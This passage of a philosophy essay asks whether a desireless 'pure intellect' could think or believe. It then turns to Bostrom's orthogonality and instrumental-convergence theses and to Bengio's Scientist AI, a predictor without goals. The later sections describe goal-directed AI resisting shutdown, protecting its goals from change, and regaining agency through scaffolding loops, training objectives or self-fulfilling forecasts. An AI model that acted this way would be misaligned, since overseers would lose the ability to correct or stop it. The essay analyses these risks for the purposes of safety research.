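Whether such patients have lost their desires depends on what a desire is in the brain. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed an answer in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). Desires typically move us to act, please us when they are satisfied, and make certain things rewarding. Most philosophers have thought that the first of these, moving us to act, is essential to desire. Schroeder thinks that reward is essential and that motivation and pleasure are its normal effects.

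Schroeder uses "reward" to mean something that drives a particular kind of learning. Suppose a child tidies her room and her father smiles. If perceiving the smile tends to strengthen whatever in her brain led to the tidying, then the smile is a reward for her. On Schroeder's theory, wanting her father to smile consists in his smile being a reward for her in this sense. He identifies the signal that drives this learning in human brains with dopamine. Robinson and colleagues summarise the main evidence, which comes from Wolfram Schultz's recordings in monkeys. Between 60% and 80% of the dopamine cells Schultz recorded fired in bursts when an untrained monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the cells fired at the cue instead.

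Researchers usually interpret the cells as signaling the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. If juice is worth 1 and the monkey expects nothing, the signal is 1. If the monkey then raises its expectation by half the difference each time, the signal falls to 0.5, then 0.25, and approaches zero as the monkey comes to expect the juice.

Berridge and Robinson's rats learned to dislike a taste despite having almost no dopamine, and Palmiter's mice learned where food was with none. These results appear to be a problem for Schroeder's theory. He can reply that the animals learned how things are, whereas his theory concerns learning from rewards what to do. The mice did fail at that kind of learning when they had to discover which lever delivered food. The reply is promising, but motivation and learning are hard to separate here. The caffeine mice may have failed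 at the levers because they were slow to fetch the pellets. *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning* (2026) also suggests that dopamine's influence on learning depends on how much effort the actions take.

Zhou and Palmiter found that their mice's dopamine cells, and the connections from them, looked normal. If, as the theory holds, food is a reward because of how the brain is wired to respond to it, the mice may still desire food after the L-dopa wears off but have no signal with which to act on that desire. The injection would then let the mice act on a desire they already had, much as a depressed person might keep desires that her illness masks.

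So an inert mind need not be a pure intellect. Schroeder borrows Galen Strawson's example of the weather watchers, creatures who are rooted to the ground and can't act or even try to. They hope for sun and are glad when it comes. If desire were only a tendency to act, these creatures couldn't want anything, but they seem to.

The theory also allows the opposite case, action without desire. Quinn's man turns on every radio he finds, but if a playing radio doesn't reward him, in Schroeder's sense, he does so without wanting it to play. A mind that could not learn from reward might have beliefs that led straight to action, and on this theory it would act with no desires. Humans may never act this way, since our thoughts lead to movement through circuits that depend on dopamine. But that is a result of how vertebrate brains evolved, and a mind built differently could lack those circuits and still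 hand the patient his pill.

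## Whether a mind without desires would think or believe at all

Thinking may need a motive, just as running downstairs does, because it is also something people do, sometimes with great effort. The idea of a pure intellect assumes that a mind can think without wanting anything. A mind that handed over the pill without any desire would still have to think about the patient, and we imagine the man in the chair working out how fast the smoke is spreading.

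### What starts an inquiry

Long before Hume, Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VI.2) that intellect by itself moves nothing, and that it leads to action only when directed at an end. *On the Soul* (III.9–10) gives some evidence. We often think of something frightening without our intellect telling us to be afraid, though the heart may jump. A person can know medicine without healing anyone. People who lack self-control follow their appetites even when reason tells them to do otherwise. Aristotle concludes that intellect never produces movement without desire, but he counts the "wish" that goes with reasoning about what is good as a desire.

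These passages are about moving a body. Aristotle also believed in a god whose only activity is thinking and who needs nothing. This god is not quite a pure intellect, since Aristotle says it enjoys its activity. It has always been thinking, so it needs no motive to begin. Human thinkers, however, take up questions and drop them, and something has to explain why.

Hume thought that curiosity leads us to inquire. Near the end of Book 2 of the *Treatise*, he calls the love of truth "the first source of all our enquiries". He thinks finding a truth pleases us because we use our minds on something difficult, not merely because it is true. Measuring two objects with compasses can show that they are the same size as correctly as a mathematical proof can, but only the proof gives much pleasure. The question must also seem fairly important, and we need some success in answering it. Hume compares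 philosophy to hunting. A rich man who could easily buy his dinner will walk for miles to shoot partridges but takes no pleasure in shooting magpies, because partridges are fit for the table.

A pure intellect would not enjoy the difficulty of a question, find the question important or care about answering it. If choosing a question and keeping at it are actions, as Smith thinks, then the Humean theory implies that a pure intellect would never begin an inquiry.

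### Thoughts that come unasked

Galen Strawson doubts that thinking involves much action. In a 2003 paper, he accepts that setting one's mind to a problem and keeping one's attention on it are things one does, but he describes the rest as "waiting for content to come to mind". Suppose the woman on the landing asks herself which staircase is safer. She can concentrate on the question, but she can't choose which answer will strike her as correct. The answer comes to her through what Strawson calls the "natural causality of reason". *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017) explains that Strawson regards such processes as "ballistic" because, once launched, they run largely without the will. Christopher Peacocke, by contrast, counts judging, calculating and deciding as actions.

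If Strawson is right, a pure intellect could still have thoughts. It could not set its mind to a question, but smoke under the door might make it think that the house was on fire, and then that the stairs would soon be impassable. In *'Mental'*, a chapter of *Mental Reality* (1994), Strawson describes someone who is stuck on a logical problem and goes on holiday. He swims and walks all day without giving the problem a thought, and when he comes back, he can see where he went wrong. His mind seems to have worked on it without any effort from him.

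This example doesn't show that a mind with no wish to solve anything would do the same. The holidaymaker had struggled with the problem before he left, and his mind may have kept working on it because he cared about it. Other examples of Strawson's have the same weakness. He wants some coffee and wonders where the filter papers are. He knows he has to go to Charing Cross and finds himself thinking about the best way to travel. These thoughts come unasked, but they come because he wants or has to do something. The patient LD, who said his mind was completely empty, may be an example of what happens when such promptings stop.

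Seli objects that Strawson sets too high a standard for action. Strawson argues that reaching a conclusion is not an act, because we can bring it about only by doing something else, such as concentrating. But we light a room by pressing a switch, and lighting the room is still something we do. Seli adds that we lack direct control even over the mental events that Strawson accepts as actions.

Strawson also appeals to how passive thinking feels to him, and Seli suspects that Strawson's theory may have produced the feeling. People usually perceive the interval between a voluntary movement and its effect as shorter than it is, and some psychologists treat this shortening as a sign of feeling in control. Lynn and colleagues found in 2014 that it was weaker in people who had just read essays against free will. Philosophers might therefore come to experience thinking as passive or active because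 they already believe it is, so these feelings are weak evidence for either view.

The disagreement between Seli and Strawson matters less for a pure intellect than for us. Seli allows that some judgements result from reasoning that starts automatically. He disagrees with Strawson mainly about deliberate thinking, which he thinks feels like our own doing partly because its result matches what we willed. A pure intellect wills nothing, so any reasoning it did would have to be automatic, and both philosophers accept that such reasoning occurs.

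Automatic reasoning still needs something to determine which conclusions it reaches. From the belief that the house is on fire, it follows that the house or the moon is on fire, that the house or Mars is on fire, and so on forever. Gilbert Harman pointed out that a sensible person doesn't clutter her mind with such trivialities. She draws the conclusions that bear on what interests her, but nothing interests a pure intellect. Habit might do some of the selecting instead. On Hume's account of causal reasoning, someone who has often met smoke together with fire passes from one to the other by custom, without reflection. A pure intellect could come to expect the stairs to burn in this way. I find it much harder to see how habit alone could let it complete a long proof in geometry.

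How much a pure intellect worked out might also depend on how it stored information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) compares sentence-like beliefs with map-like ones. If beliefs are like sentences, changing "the peak is 15 km north of the river" to "20 km" leaves every other sentence as it was, and the mind has to infer the consequences. If beliefs are like a map, moving the peak changes its distance from everything else at once. A pure intellect with map-like beliefs would therefore get many consequences without having to infer them. But a map can't easily represent that there are some lakes to the east without showing how many and where, so this would not help with every kind of belief.

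### Investigation without curiosity

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a very intelligent mind could investigate the world without feeling curious about it, because calculation could replace curiosity. Someone who sees an odd patch of dirt may poke at it out of curiosity and find buried treasure. A mind without that impulse could notice that information often proves useful for reasons nobody foresaw. It could then adopt a policy of always investigating strange noises, and investigating discoloured ground when that takes little effort.

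This seems right, and it shows that Hume's pleasure in discovery is not the only possible source of inquiry. But the mind they describe has goals. One of their examples is a mind that wants to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes, and it investigates things because what it learns may help it make more of them. Without that goal or any other, information has no value in the calculation, so the calculation never favours looking over not looking.

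Yudkowsky and Soares also ask whether such a mind would give itself a sense of curiosity, since discovery is enjoyable. They answer that the cube-maker would refuse, because pursuing enjoyment would use up resources and leave it with fewer cubes. A pure intellect wants no cubes, so it would lack this reason to refuse, but it would also have no motive to make itself curious or to object if someone else did.

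### Belief as something to steer by

Some theories of belief imply that a pure intellect can't even believe that the house is on fire, contrary to what we have assumed so far. Frank Ramsey, writing in the 1920s, described the basic kind of belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". He also suggested that a chicken's belief that a certain kind of caterpillar is poisonous might consist in its avoiding such caterpillars, which is useful only if they are poisonous.

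Robert Stalnaker gave the idea a more general form in *Inquiry* (1984). He holds that a person believes that P if she is disposed to do what would generally get her the things she wants, whatever those may be, if P and the rest of her beliefs were true. His corresponding definition of desire, quoted in Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), is that a person desires that P if she is inclined to do what would help make P true, supposing her beliefs are correct.

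Suppose the woman on the landing wants to get out and believes that only the back stairs are clear. On Stalnaker's account, she has this belief because she is disposed to do what would get her out if the back stairs were clear, such as turning left. Another tenant with the same desire turns right because he believes that only the front stairs are clear. The man in the chair has no desires, so none of his actions could satisfy a desire in one kind of world but not in another. It seems to follow that he believes nothing about the stairs.

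We might say instead that if he has no desires, whatever he does satisfies all of them. But then he would count as believing both that the back stairs are clear and that they are blocked. On either reading, the definition doesn't determine what he believes. If the definition is correct, nobody could lose every desire and keep his beliefs, so a pure intellect would be impossible rather than merely inactive.

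A defender of the pure intellect can reply that the man still has the disposition in a conditional form, because he would take the back stairs if he wanted to leave. Philosophers say something similar about a woman who has just become paralysed. She believes it is raining, and she would fetch her umbrella if she recovered.

This reply may make dispositions too easy to have. In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan (2007) argues that Gandhi would have tried to commit murders if he had come to believe that serial murder was desirable and that the conditions for it were right, but that it would be absurd to conclude he was disposed to murder. Milligan therefore rules out triggers that involve a change in what a person believes to be desirable, or in which acts he believes would bring about a desired result. He also accepts Strawson's rule that turning something into an agent can't be a trigger. Without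 that rule, a heap of the chemicals in Milligan's body would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would do so if somebody first assembled it into Milligan.

Milligan's point about desires applies here too. He thinks a paralysed person is still an agent, whose frustration comes partly from having dispositions that lead to no action. The man in the chair has no such frustration. If a mind without desires is not an agent, giving him a desire turns him into one, and by Strawson's rule the change can't show what he was disposed to do before it.

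We can compare two men without desires, one who takes the back stairs to be clear and one who takes the front stairs to be clear. If we give both the same desire to get out, they will go different ways. The new desire can't explain the difference, since they share it, so they must have differed already. Gandhi's case is different, because the imagined change supplies the murderous aim he lacked. The comparison doesn't prove that the men had beliefs, since somebody could call what they had mere stored information, but it does show that their minds represented the stairs differently before they wanted anything.

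### The Weather Watchers

The rooted weather watchers that Schroeder borrowed from Strawson have beliefs as well as desires, so they are also a test case for the link between belief and action. One who sees dark clouds gather might expect rain, hope the clouds will pass, and be disappointed when they don't.

Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story succeeds in separating desire from action, but finds little argument for Strawson's further claim that wanting is tied by its nature to pleasure and displeasure.

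Milligan gives the example of a man whose best friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is just water. The man has no interest in the planet, but he wants his friend to be right, so he wants the substance to be water. He can do nothing to make it so, and he feels no frustration that might show in other behaviour. Milligan says that such a desire has a "borrowed seriousness", because the man takes it seriously only out of concern for his friend.

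Some beliefs may never affect what a person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an American who never travels and believes that there is at least one church in Nice. A follower of Ramsey could say that this counts as a belief only because it belongs with the many other beliefs she acts on every day. Similarly, a banknote that nobody ever spends is money only because people spend other banknotes. A pure intellect never acts on anything it supposedly believes, so on this view it would have no beliefs.

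If the Weather Watchers are possible, this reply fails, since none of their beliefs guides any behaviour. But they don't show that there can be belief without desire, because they have desires. A supporter of Stalnaker's approach could broaden Stalnaker's definition to include feelings. For a creature that hopes for sun, believing that rain is coming might consist partly in being disposed to feel disappointed. Its beliefs would then still depend on its desires, even though it never acts.

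So we need to take away the watcher's hopes as well. She now sees the clouds gather without minding what happens. She will never be disappointed again, and she may notice less of the weather because it no longer interests her. But she could still expect rain, and stop expecting it when the sky clears. She could be surprised if snow fell from a blue sky, and she could conclude from wet ground at dawn that it had rained in the night. None of this seems to require her to care about the weather.

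It is natural to call these states beliefs, especially if she once had hopes and lost them. Suppose she has long known that a river lies to the north. One night she stops caring about anything, and a week later her hopes return. It would be odd to say that she lost her belief about the river that night and regained it a week later without learning anything. This argument is weaker for a mind that never had desires, since we can't point to a time when its states clearly were beliefs.

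Strawson says that we have "a powerful intuition" that only a being with experiences can believe anything. The watcher meets this condition because she sees the clouds, even though she has no hopes, but a machine with no experiences would fail it however well it forecast the weather. He offers this as an intuition, not an argument, but if it is right, belief depends on experience instead of desire.

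### Belief as a response to evidence

Many theories of belief give action a smaller role than Stalnaker does. Functionalists, who define mental states by their typical causes and effects, usually say that we form beliefs through perception and by inference from other beliefs. They add that a belief about means, combined with a desire, leads to an intention, and that people tend to assert what they believe when conditions favour sincerity. The watcher without hopes has the perceptions and may have the inferences. She forms no intentions, but functionalists expect an intention only where there is also a desire, so her case is consistent with their account. Whether she has beliefs then depends on how much weight we give to a state's causes and how much to its effects on behaviour.

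Other philosophers emphasise standards instead. Shah and Velleman argue that thinking of a state as a belief means thinking of it as correct only if it is true. Grace Helton argues that a believer must be able to revise her beliefs rationally. A pure intellect could meet both conditions. If it took smoke as a sign of fire and the smoke turned out to be steam, its belief in a fire would be mistaken, and it could give the belief up.

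Accounts of belief that start from tracking the world may not count a pure intellect as a believer. Fred Dretske held that a creature represents something when it has an inner system whose function is to indicate it. Certain bacteria, for example, have internal magnets that guide them down towards water with little oxygen, which is safer for them. Dretske didn't think that these bacteria have beliefs, because he thought belief requires many such systems, some of them acquired by learning, that work together and are ready to guide behaviour. A pure intellect could track far more than a bacterium and still have no systems ready to guide behaviour, though Dretske regarded the exact boundary of belief as largely a matter of terminology.

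Daniel Dennett's theory is harder to reconcile with the idea of belief without desire. He holds that a creature has beliefs if we can predict what it does by supposing that it acts rationally on its beliefs and desires. Supposing this of the man in the chair doesn't help us, since we can predict that he will stay there just as well by treating him as an inanimate object. But this seems a better account of how we find out what others believe than of what belief is, because the two men in chairs would still differ even if nobody could discover the difference.

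Eric Schwitzgebel allows for an intermediate answer. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), he describes a belief as a cluster of dispositions to act, feel and think. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to go there when she wants one, feel surprised if the fridge is empty, and conclude that there is beer in the house. A pure intellect might feel the surprise and draw the conclusion, but it would never want a beer. On this view, it would resemble a believer in some respects and not in others, and there might be no further fact about whether it really believed.

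In *The Nature of Believing*, Hunter thinks that to believe something is to be in a position to do, think and feel things in light of a possibility, and he denies that belief is a disposition. A belief affects one's reasons for using one's abilities but doesn't add to those abilities. Hunter compares believing to owning. A person can own a ladder without ever wanting to climb it, and a pure intellect could likewise be in a position to think in light of the fire even if it had no use for the thought.

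Hunter's account of desire is much further from the usual one. He says that to want something is just to lack what one needs to be good in some way. So the man in the chair may want to leave the house without being at all inclined to leave. Humeans don't understand desire this way, since such a want doesn't set a goal, but Hunter's account shows how much the possibility of a pure intellect depends on which states we take away.

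The view that an inferential role is enough for belief also depends on whether inferring is an action. If Peacocke is right that judging and reasoning are things we do, and every action needs a desire, then a pure intellect never judges or reasons. Only perception could change its states, and it would be doubtful whether they had the role beliefs are supposed to have. If Strawson is right, the man in the chair could smell the smoke, come to believe that the house was on fire, and realise that the stairs would soon be gone, but he still wouldn't turn his head to look at the door.

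## What a superintelligent reasoner without motives would be

If a pure intellect can have beliefs, it could presumably have a great many and reason from them better than any person does. At the extreme it would be a superintelligence, a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that we can't assume such a mind would have admirable aims. People often expect it to, because they associate great knowledge with wisdom.

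Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, meaning something a mind pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the digits of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple mind might have no room for a complicated goal. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version that excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe.

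### What Bostrom needs from Hume

Bostrom points out that the Humean theory separates belief from motive, and so undercuts the obvious objection that enough intelligence would bring certain beliefs, perhaps about what is good, and that these beliefs would give certain motives to any mind that held them. He cites Smith, Lewis and Sinhababu as defenders of the theory.

An objector could still say that the beliefs create the desire. To block that reply, Bostrom needs the stronger Humean claim to hold for every possible mind. Smith's argument doesn't establish the stronger claim, and Sinhababu defends his Desire-Out, Desire-In principle only for human beings.

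Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume, however. He describes three ways it could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever those beliefs moved it to do. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring such beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to a belief or a desire, even though it worked towards a goal.

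These possibilities are less help with a pure intellect. It has no standing desires, so if a belief gave it even a faint motive, nothing would outweigh that motive. A system with no beliefs isn't a pure intellect. The remaining possibility is that a mind could be superintelligent and still lack the motivating beliefs. Whether it could depends on what we mean by intelligence.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He illustrates the definition with a man Derek Parfit invented, who cares about pain in the usual way except when it will come on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether it is, because the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants. Similarly, he says, a mind could be flawless at means-ends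 reasoning but lack a faculty it would need to understand moral facts fully.

### A mind with no final goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about agents that have goals. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. Armstrong says he has to assume his agents have goals. His informal test is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this test, a machine that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has making ice cream as one of its goals. The test is probably too broad, since a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on the rim would also pass. A pure intellect has no place on Bostrom's graph, and we can't infer from the orthogonality thesis whether one could exist.

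A superintelligent reasoner without motives could still be intelligent by Bostrom's definition. A chess master who has lost all interest in the game can still see the winning move when somebody shows her the board. Similarly, a mind could work out how to get people out of a burning house without wanting them to get out. Armstrong imagines a computer with unlimited power, placed outside the universe, that calculates the future course of events. He pairs it with an obedient agent inside the universe that has a goal and takes the computer's advice. He calls the pair an "ultimate agent", although only the agent inside the universe needs a goal.

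Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, depends heavily on agents having goals. According to this thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same means, including their own survival, better technology and more resources. He argues that an agent whose final goal extends into the future has a reason to survive, because it can then act later to make success more likely.

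Suppose a machine wants a bridge finished next year. It thinks the chance of this is 0.9 if it keeps running and 0.4 if somebody switches it off. If it values a finished bridge at 1 and an unfinished one at 0, staying on is worth 0.5 to it, even if it has no final desire to survive. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes staying in operation as a stepping stone towards almost any other goal. A pure intellect has no final goal, so this argument doesn't apply to it. A mind that values every outcome equally, for example, gains nothing by staying on.

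Bostrom also argues that agents will protect their final goals from change, since an agent that stops wanting paperclips will probably make fewer of them. A pure intellect has no goals to protect, so it would have no reason to stop anyone from switching it off. It would also have no reason to stop someone who wanted to use it from giving it the goal of making paperclips.

A pure intellect would have no reason to become more intelligent. Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain because it has less use for it once settled. A pure intellect would never have had a use for its intelligence, so somebody else would have to make it superintelligent. Its behavior would then depend heavily on how they built it.

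These arguments concern only what a mind has reason to do. A machine with no final goal might still resist being switched off, either because its designers gave it a reflex to do so or because it imitates people who want to live.

### What "motivationless" could mean in a machine

A machine without motives might output nothing. Like the man in the chair as he is usually pictured, a computer in the burning house might work out how long each staircase will last but have no mechanism for turning its conclusions into words or movements. But silence is poor evidence that a machine has no motives, since it might have goals and no means of acting on them. People with locked-in syndrome, for example, are conscious and have desires but can hardly move.

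Another kind of machine would always output something, and a default or a tie-breaking rule would determine what. Suppose a robot in the burning house scores "leave" and "stay" equally, because no outcome matters to it, and its program settles ties alphabetically. The robot leaves because "leave" comes before "stay", and nothing about the fire or the street affects the choice. If a programmer had labelled the first option "walk out", the robot would have stayed and burned.

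Some tie-breaking rules would give the robot a motive, though. If the program settled ties by choosing whichever option left more people alive, saving lives would be one of the robot's goals, even if the programmer called it a default. The alphabetical rule is different because it ignores the options' consequences. A powerful machine following it could still cause a disaster, but would be unlikely to cause the same disaster repeatedly by different routes, as a machine pursuing that disaster might.

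A third machine would answer questions because someone built it to, and the person asking would supply the goal. A pocket calculator shows that 17 × 23 is 391 without wanting to help. If the woman on the landing asks a forecasting machine which staircase is safer, her desire to get out explains what she does with the answer. A murderer could ask the same question to find out where to wait for her, and he would get the same answer. In both cases the machine may have a belief about the staircases, but only the person has a desire.

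### The Scientist AI

Bengio has worked for several years on a design of the third kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it the Scientist AI and proposes it as a safer alternative to machines that pursue goals. LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio is scientific director, contrasts a scientist, who tries to understand and predict the world, with an agent, which tries to change the world to get what it wants.

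The design has two main parts. The world model produces theories about what causes what, and gives each one a probability that depends on how simple it is and how well it fits the data. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and averages over the theories to estimate the probability that the answer is true.

Suppose the question is whether the back stairs will be impassable within ten minutes, and there are two theories about where the fire began. Before anyone notices smoke at the door, the kitchen theory has a probability of 0.6 and the attic theory 0.4. Smoke would appear there with probability 0.5 if the fire began in the kitchen and 0.25 if it began in the attic. Multiplying gives 0.3 and 0.1, so once the smoke appears the two theories have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If the kitchen theory gives the stairs a 0.8 chance of being impassable and the attic theory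 gives them 0.2, the answer is

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, a human scientist might go and look for more evidence. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would average over both theories and have no drive to find out which is true. This system differs from the active inference systems that seek information even when they have no preferred outcomes.

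Bengio and his co-authors divide agency into intelligence, affordances (what a system can do) and goal-directedness (its preference for some outcomes over others). The Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with very limited affordances, since it can only give probabilities, and no goal-directedness. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that an intelligent system with vast powers but no goals would have no reason to use those powers in one way rather than another. A tie-breaking rule could still make it use them in a particular way.

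The designers try to keep goals out in two ways, the first of which concerns the data. People write to persuade, flatter or deceive, so a system that learns to continue their sentences may also learn to imitate their aims. The Scientist AI would instead learn from records of who said what. It is true, for example, that Ptolemy wrote something like "the Sun revolves around the Earth", even though the claim is false. The system treats the truth of the claim as a separate question and assigns it a probability.

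The other way concerns feedback. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that training never reward the question-answering part, now called the Predictor, for what happens after people use its answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Developers may not even choose between two saved versions by checking which made better predictions after release, because the more successful version might have influenced the events it predicted.

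Ordinary code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, then decides what to do with its answers. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps will produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they will. The scaffold then has the Predictor estimate the chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, compared with releasing nothing. If that estimate is 30%, far above the designers' limit, the user receives only a symbol meaning "no prediction".

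A Humean should find this arrangement familiar. The Predictor only estimates how likely the harm is. The limit in the scaffold withholds the answer, and the designers put it there because they don't want people to be poisoned. The whole system therefore behaves as if it had an aversion to harm, even if the Predictor has none.

### How a goal could get back in

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe several ways in which agency could return. The simplest is that a user could write a program that repeatedly asks the system what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, and includes the results in the next question. The system would still only be answering questions, but together with the program it would pursue the goal. The arguments about instrumental goals would then apply again, because the best plan might include keeping the system running if that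 helped to achieve the goal.

A goal could also enter through the training objective. If the developers rewarded accuracy over the long run, the system might learn to make the world easier to predict. Memory is another risk, because a system must store a goal somewhere to pursue it from one question to the next. The Scientist AI is therefore supposed to start afresh with each question.

A theory could also fit the data while containing hidden instructions. The paper calls this unlikely because longer theories start with lower probabilities. Each extra bit of description halves the starting probability, so ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable. Instructions for an elaborate plot would need far more than ten bits.

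The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues also puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It groups possible Predictors by how well they do on the training objective. If R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that fraction, then the probability is at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

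These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on C being small. The paper argues that it is, because large-scale harm would require many coordinated wrong answers and nothing in the training rewards that coordination. But it doesn't prove that training could never favour dangerous Predictors by accident. The bound also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that people build on top of the Predictor. LawZero is still building the Scientist AI, so for now it is better evidence that engineers can describe a reasoner without motives than that they can make one.

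Bengio intends the Predictor to become more than an adviser. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that developers could use it to build an agent with similar guarantees of honesty. The agent would have goals, but its designers would have given it those goals openly.

### Whether answering is acting

A natural objection is that a machine that answers questions does act, because its answers change what people do, and that it must therefore have a desire if every action needs one.

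But an output can have effects without being an action. Sailors return to harbour when a barometer falls, but the barometer has no wish to protect them. A better test is whether the output would change if its consequences changed while the evidence stayed the same. Suppose the woman on the landing would panic and fall if she heard that the back stairs had a 0.65 chance of becoming impassable. A friend who knew this might tell her they were probably fine. The Predictor, if it works as intended, would still output 0.65. LawZero uses "care" in this minimal sense, so a system cares about the consequences of its outputs only if those consequences influence what it outputs.

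Quinn's man may have a desire to turn on radios, but the Predictor's disposition to answer is more like a calculator's than like his. We might expect the man to try the handle if a radio were behind a locked door, whereas the Predictor would not look for another way to deliver its answer if somebody unplugged its screen.

The objection is harder to meet when an answer affects what it is about. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues worried that several different predictions might each come true if the machine made them, so even a pure predictor could in effect choose among them. For example, if people ask a trusted machine how likely a bank is to fail this week, its forecast can affect whether they withdraw their money, and therefore whether the bank fails.

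| Forecast the machine publishes | Chance of failure after people read it |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 |

Two of these forecasts would be accurate. If the machine publishes a 0.05 chance that the bank will fail, people relax and the chance is 0.05. If it publishes 0.90, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 0.90. Aiming at accuracy can't settle which of the two to publish, but the choice probably decides whether the bank survives.

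The first proposal was to ask what would happen if the machine's answer had no influence on the world, for instance because somebody deleted it at once. This question has a single answer, 0.10, but that answer becomes false when people read it. In the later version of the design, the Predictor fills in the table by estimating the chance of failure for each forecast that the machine might publish. Each entry has one correct value, so the Predictor has nothing to choose, and the scaffold picks the forecast by rules that people can inspect. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that this moves the problem of several consistent answers from the Predictor to the scaffold, and looks for a way to settle it that leaves no discretion.

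Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a rule could select a prediction without regard to its consequences, for example by picking the one that commits least about the future. If this means the forecast closest to an even chance, the machine would publish 0.90 and the bank would probably collapse, even though nobody wanted that and the rule worked as designed. A different rule could pick 0.05, the accurate forecast that does less harm, but that rule builds in a preference for banks staying solvent.

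So the objection succeeds against the complete system. When the system has to publish one of several accurate forecasts, either an arbitrary rule or somebody's preference will affect what happens to the bank. But it doesn't follow that the Predictor wants anything. To fill in the table, it needs to know how depositors behave, but it doesn't need a view about whether they should keep their savings.

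### Whether enough knowledge would supply a motive

A rationalist can accept that engineers might build such a machine and still predict that it would not stay motiveless. If some truths move anyone who understands them, a machine that understood everything would eventually come across one. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses an argument of this kind that he takes from Olle Häggström:

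1. There are objective moral truths.
2. We can know them, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it ought to do.

The first premise is moral realism and the third is a strong form of motivational internalism. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% did the same for internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both, but Dung expects the real figure to be lower, because realists are more likely to reject internalism.

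The argument would be especially powerful if it applied to a pure intellect. A superintelligence that loved paperclips might have some motivation to spare us but a stronger one to turn our atoms into paperclips. A pure intellect would have no competing motive when it acquired its first moral one, so it would presumably act on it.

Other philosophers base their arguments more on how minds learn than on what moral judgement is. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence should be better than we are at moral reasoning, as at everything else, and able to see that making paperclips isn't worthwhile. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its intelligence.

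Even if knowledge does supply motives, we might not welcome them. *What might superintelligences value?*, published by Oxford University Press, describes the Kantian view that the desires of rational beings will eventually converge. The essay argues that every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with any goal. While trying to understand the universe, superintelligences might discover a God or a cosmic purpose that transformed what they wanted, and human beings might be irrelevant to it. Machines designed to be friendly might then set us aside, perhaps reluctantly, for something they considered more important.

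A pure intellect would never look for a cosmic purpose, so it would learn of one only if its builders supplied the knowledge. If that knowledge could motivate a mind that had wanted nothing before, a pure intellect would be more likely to act on the purpose than a friendly machine, which would have some concern for us to weigh against it.

Dung replies that understanding morality doesn't entail caring about it. A superintelligence could give the best answers about what it ought to do, and write excellent papers on ethics, while wanting only paperclips. It might also be able to reconsider its goals but have no motive to change them, since changing them would probably mean fewer paperclips.

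This reply assumes that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to a goal the system already has. That assumption is close to Sinhababu's principle, extended from humans to machines, and rationalists deny it. Dung's example also depends on the system already having the goal of making paperclips. A pure intellect has no goal that a new motive would threaten, so it would have no reason to avoid acquiring a motive. Whether moral reflection could give it one depends on whether it reasons as Sinhababu thinks we do or as his Angels do.

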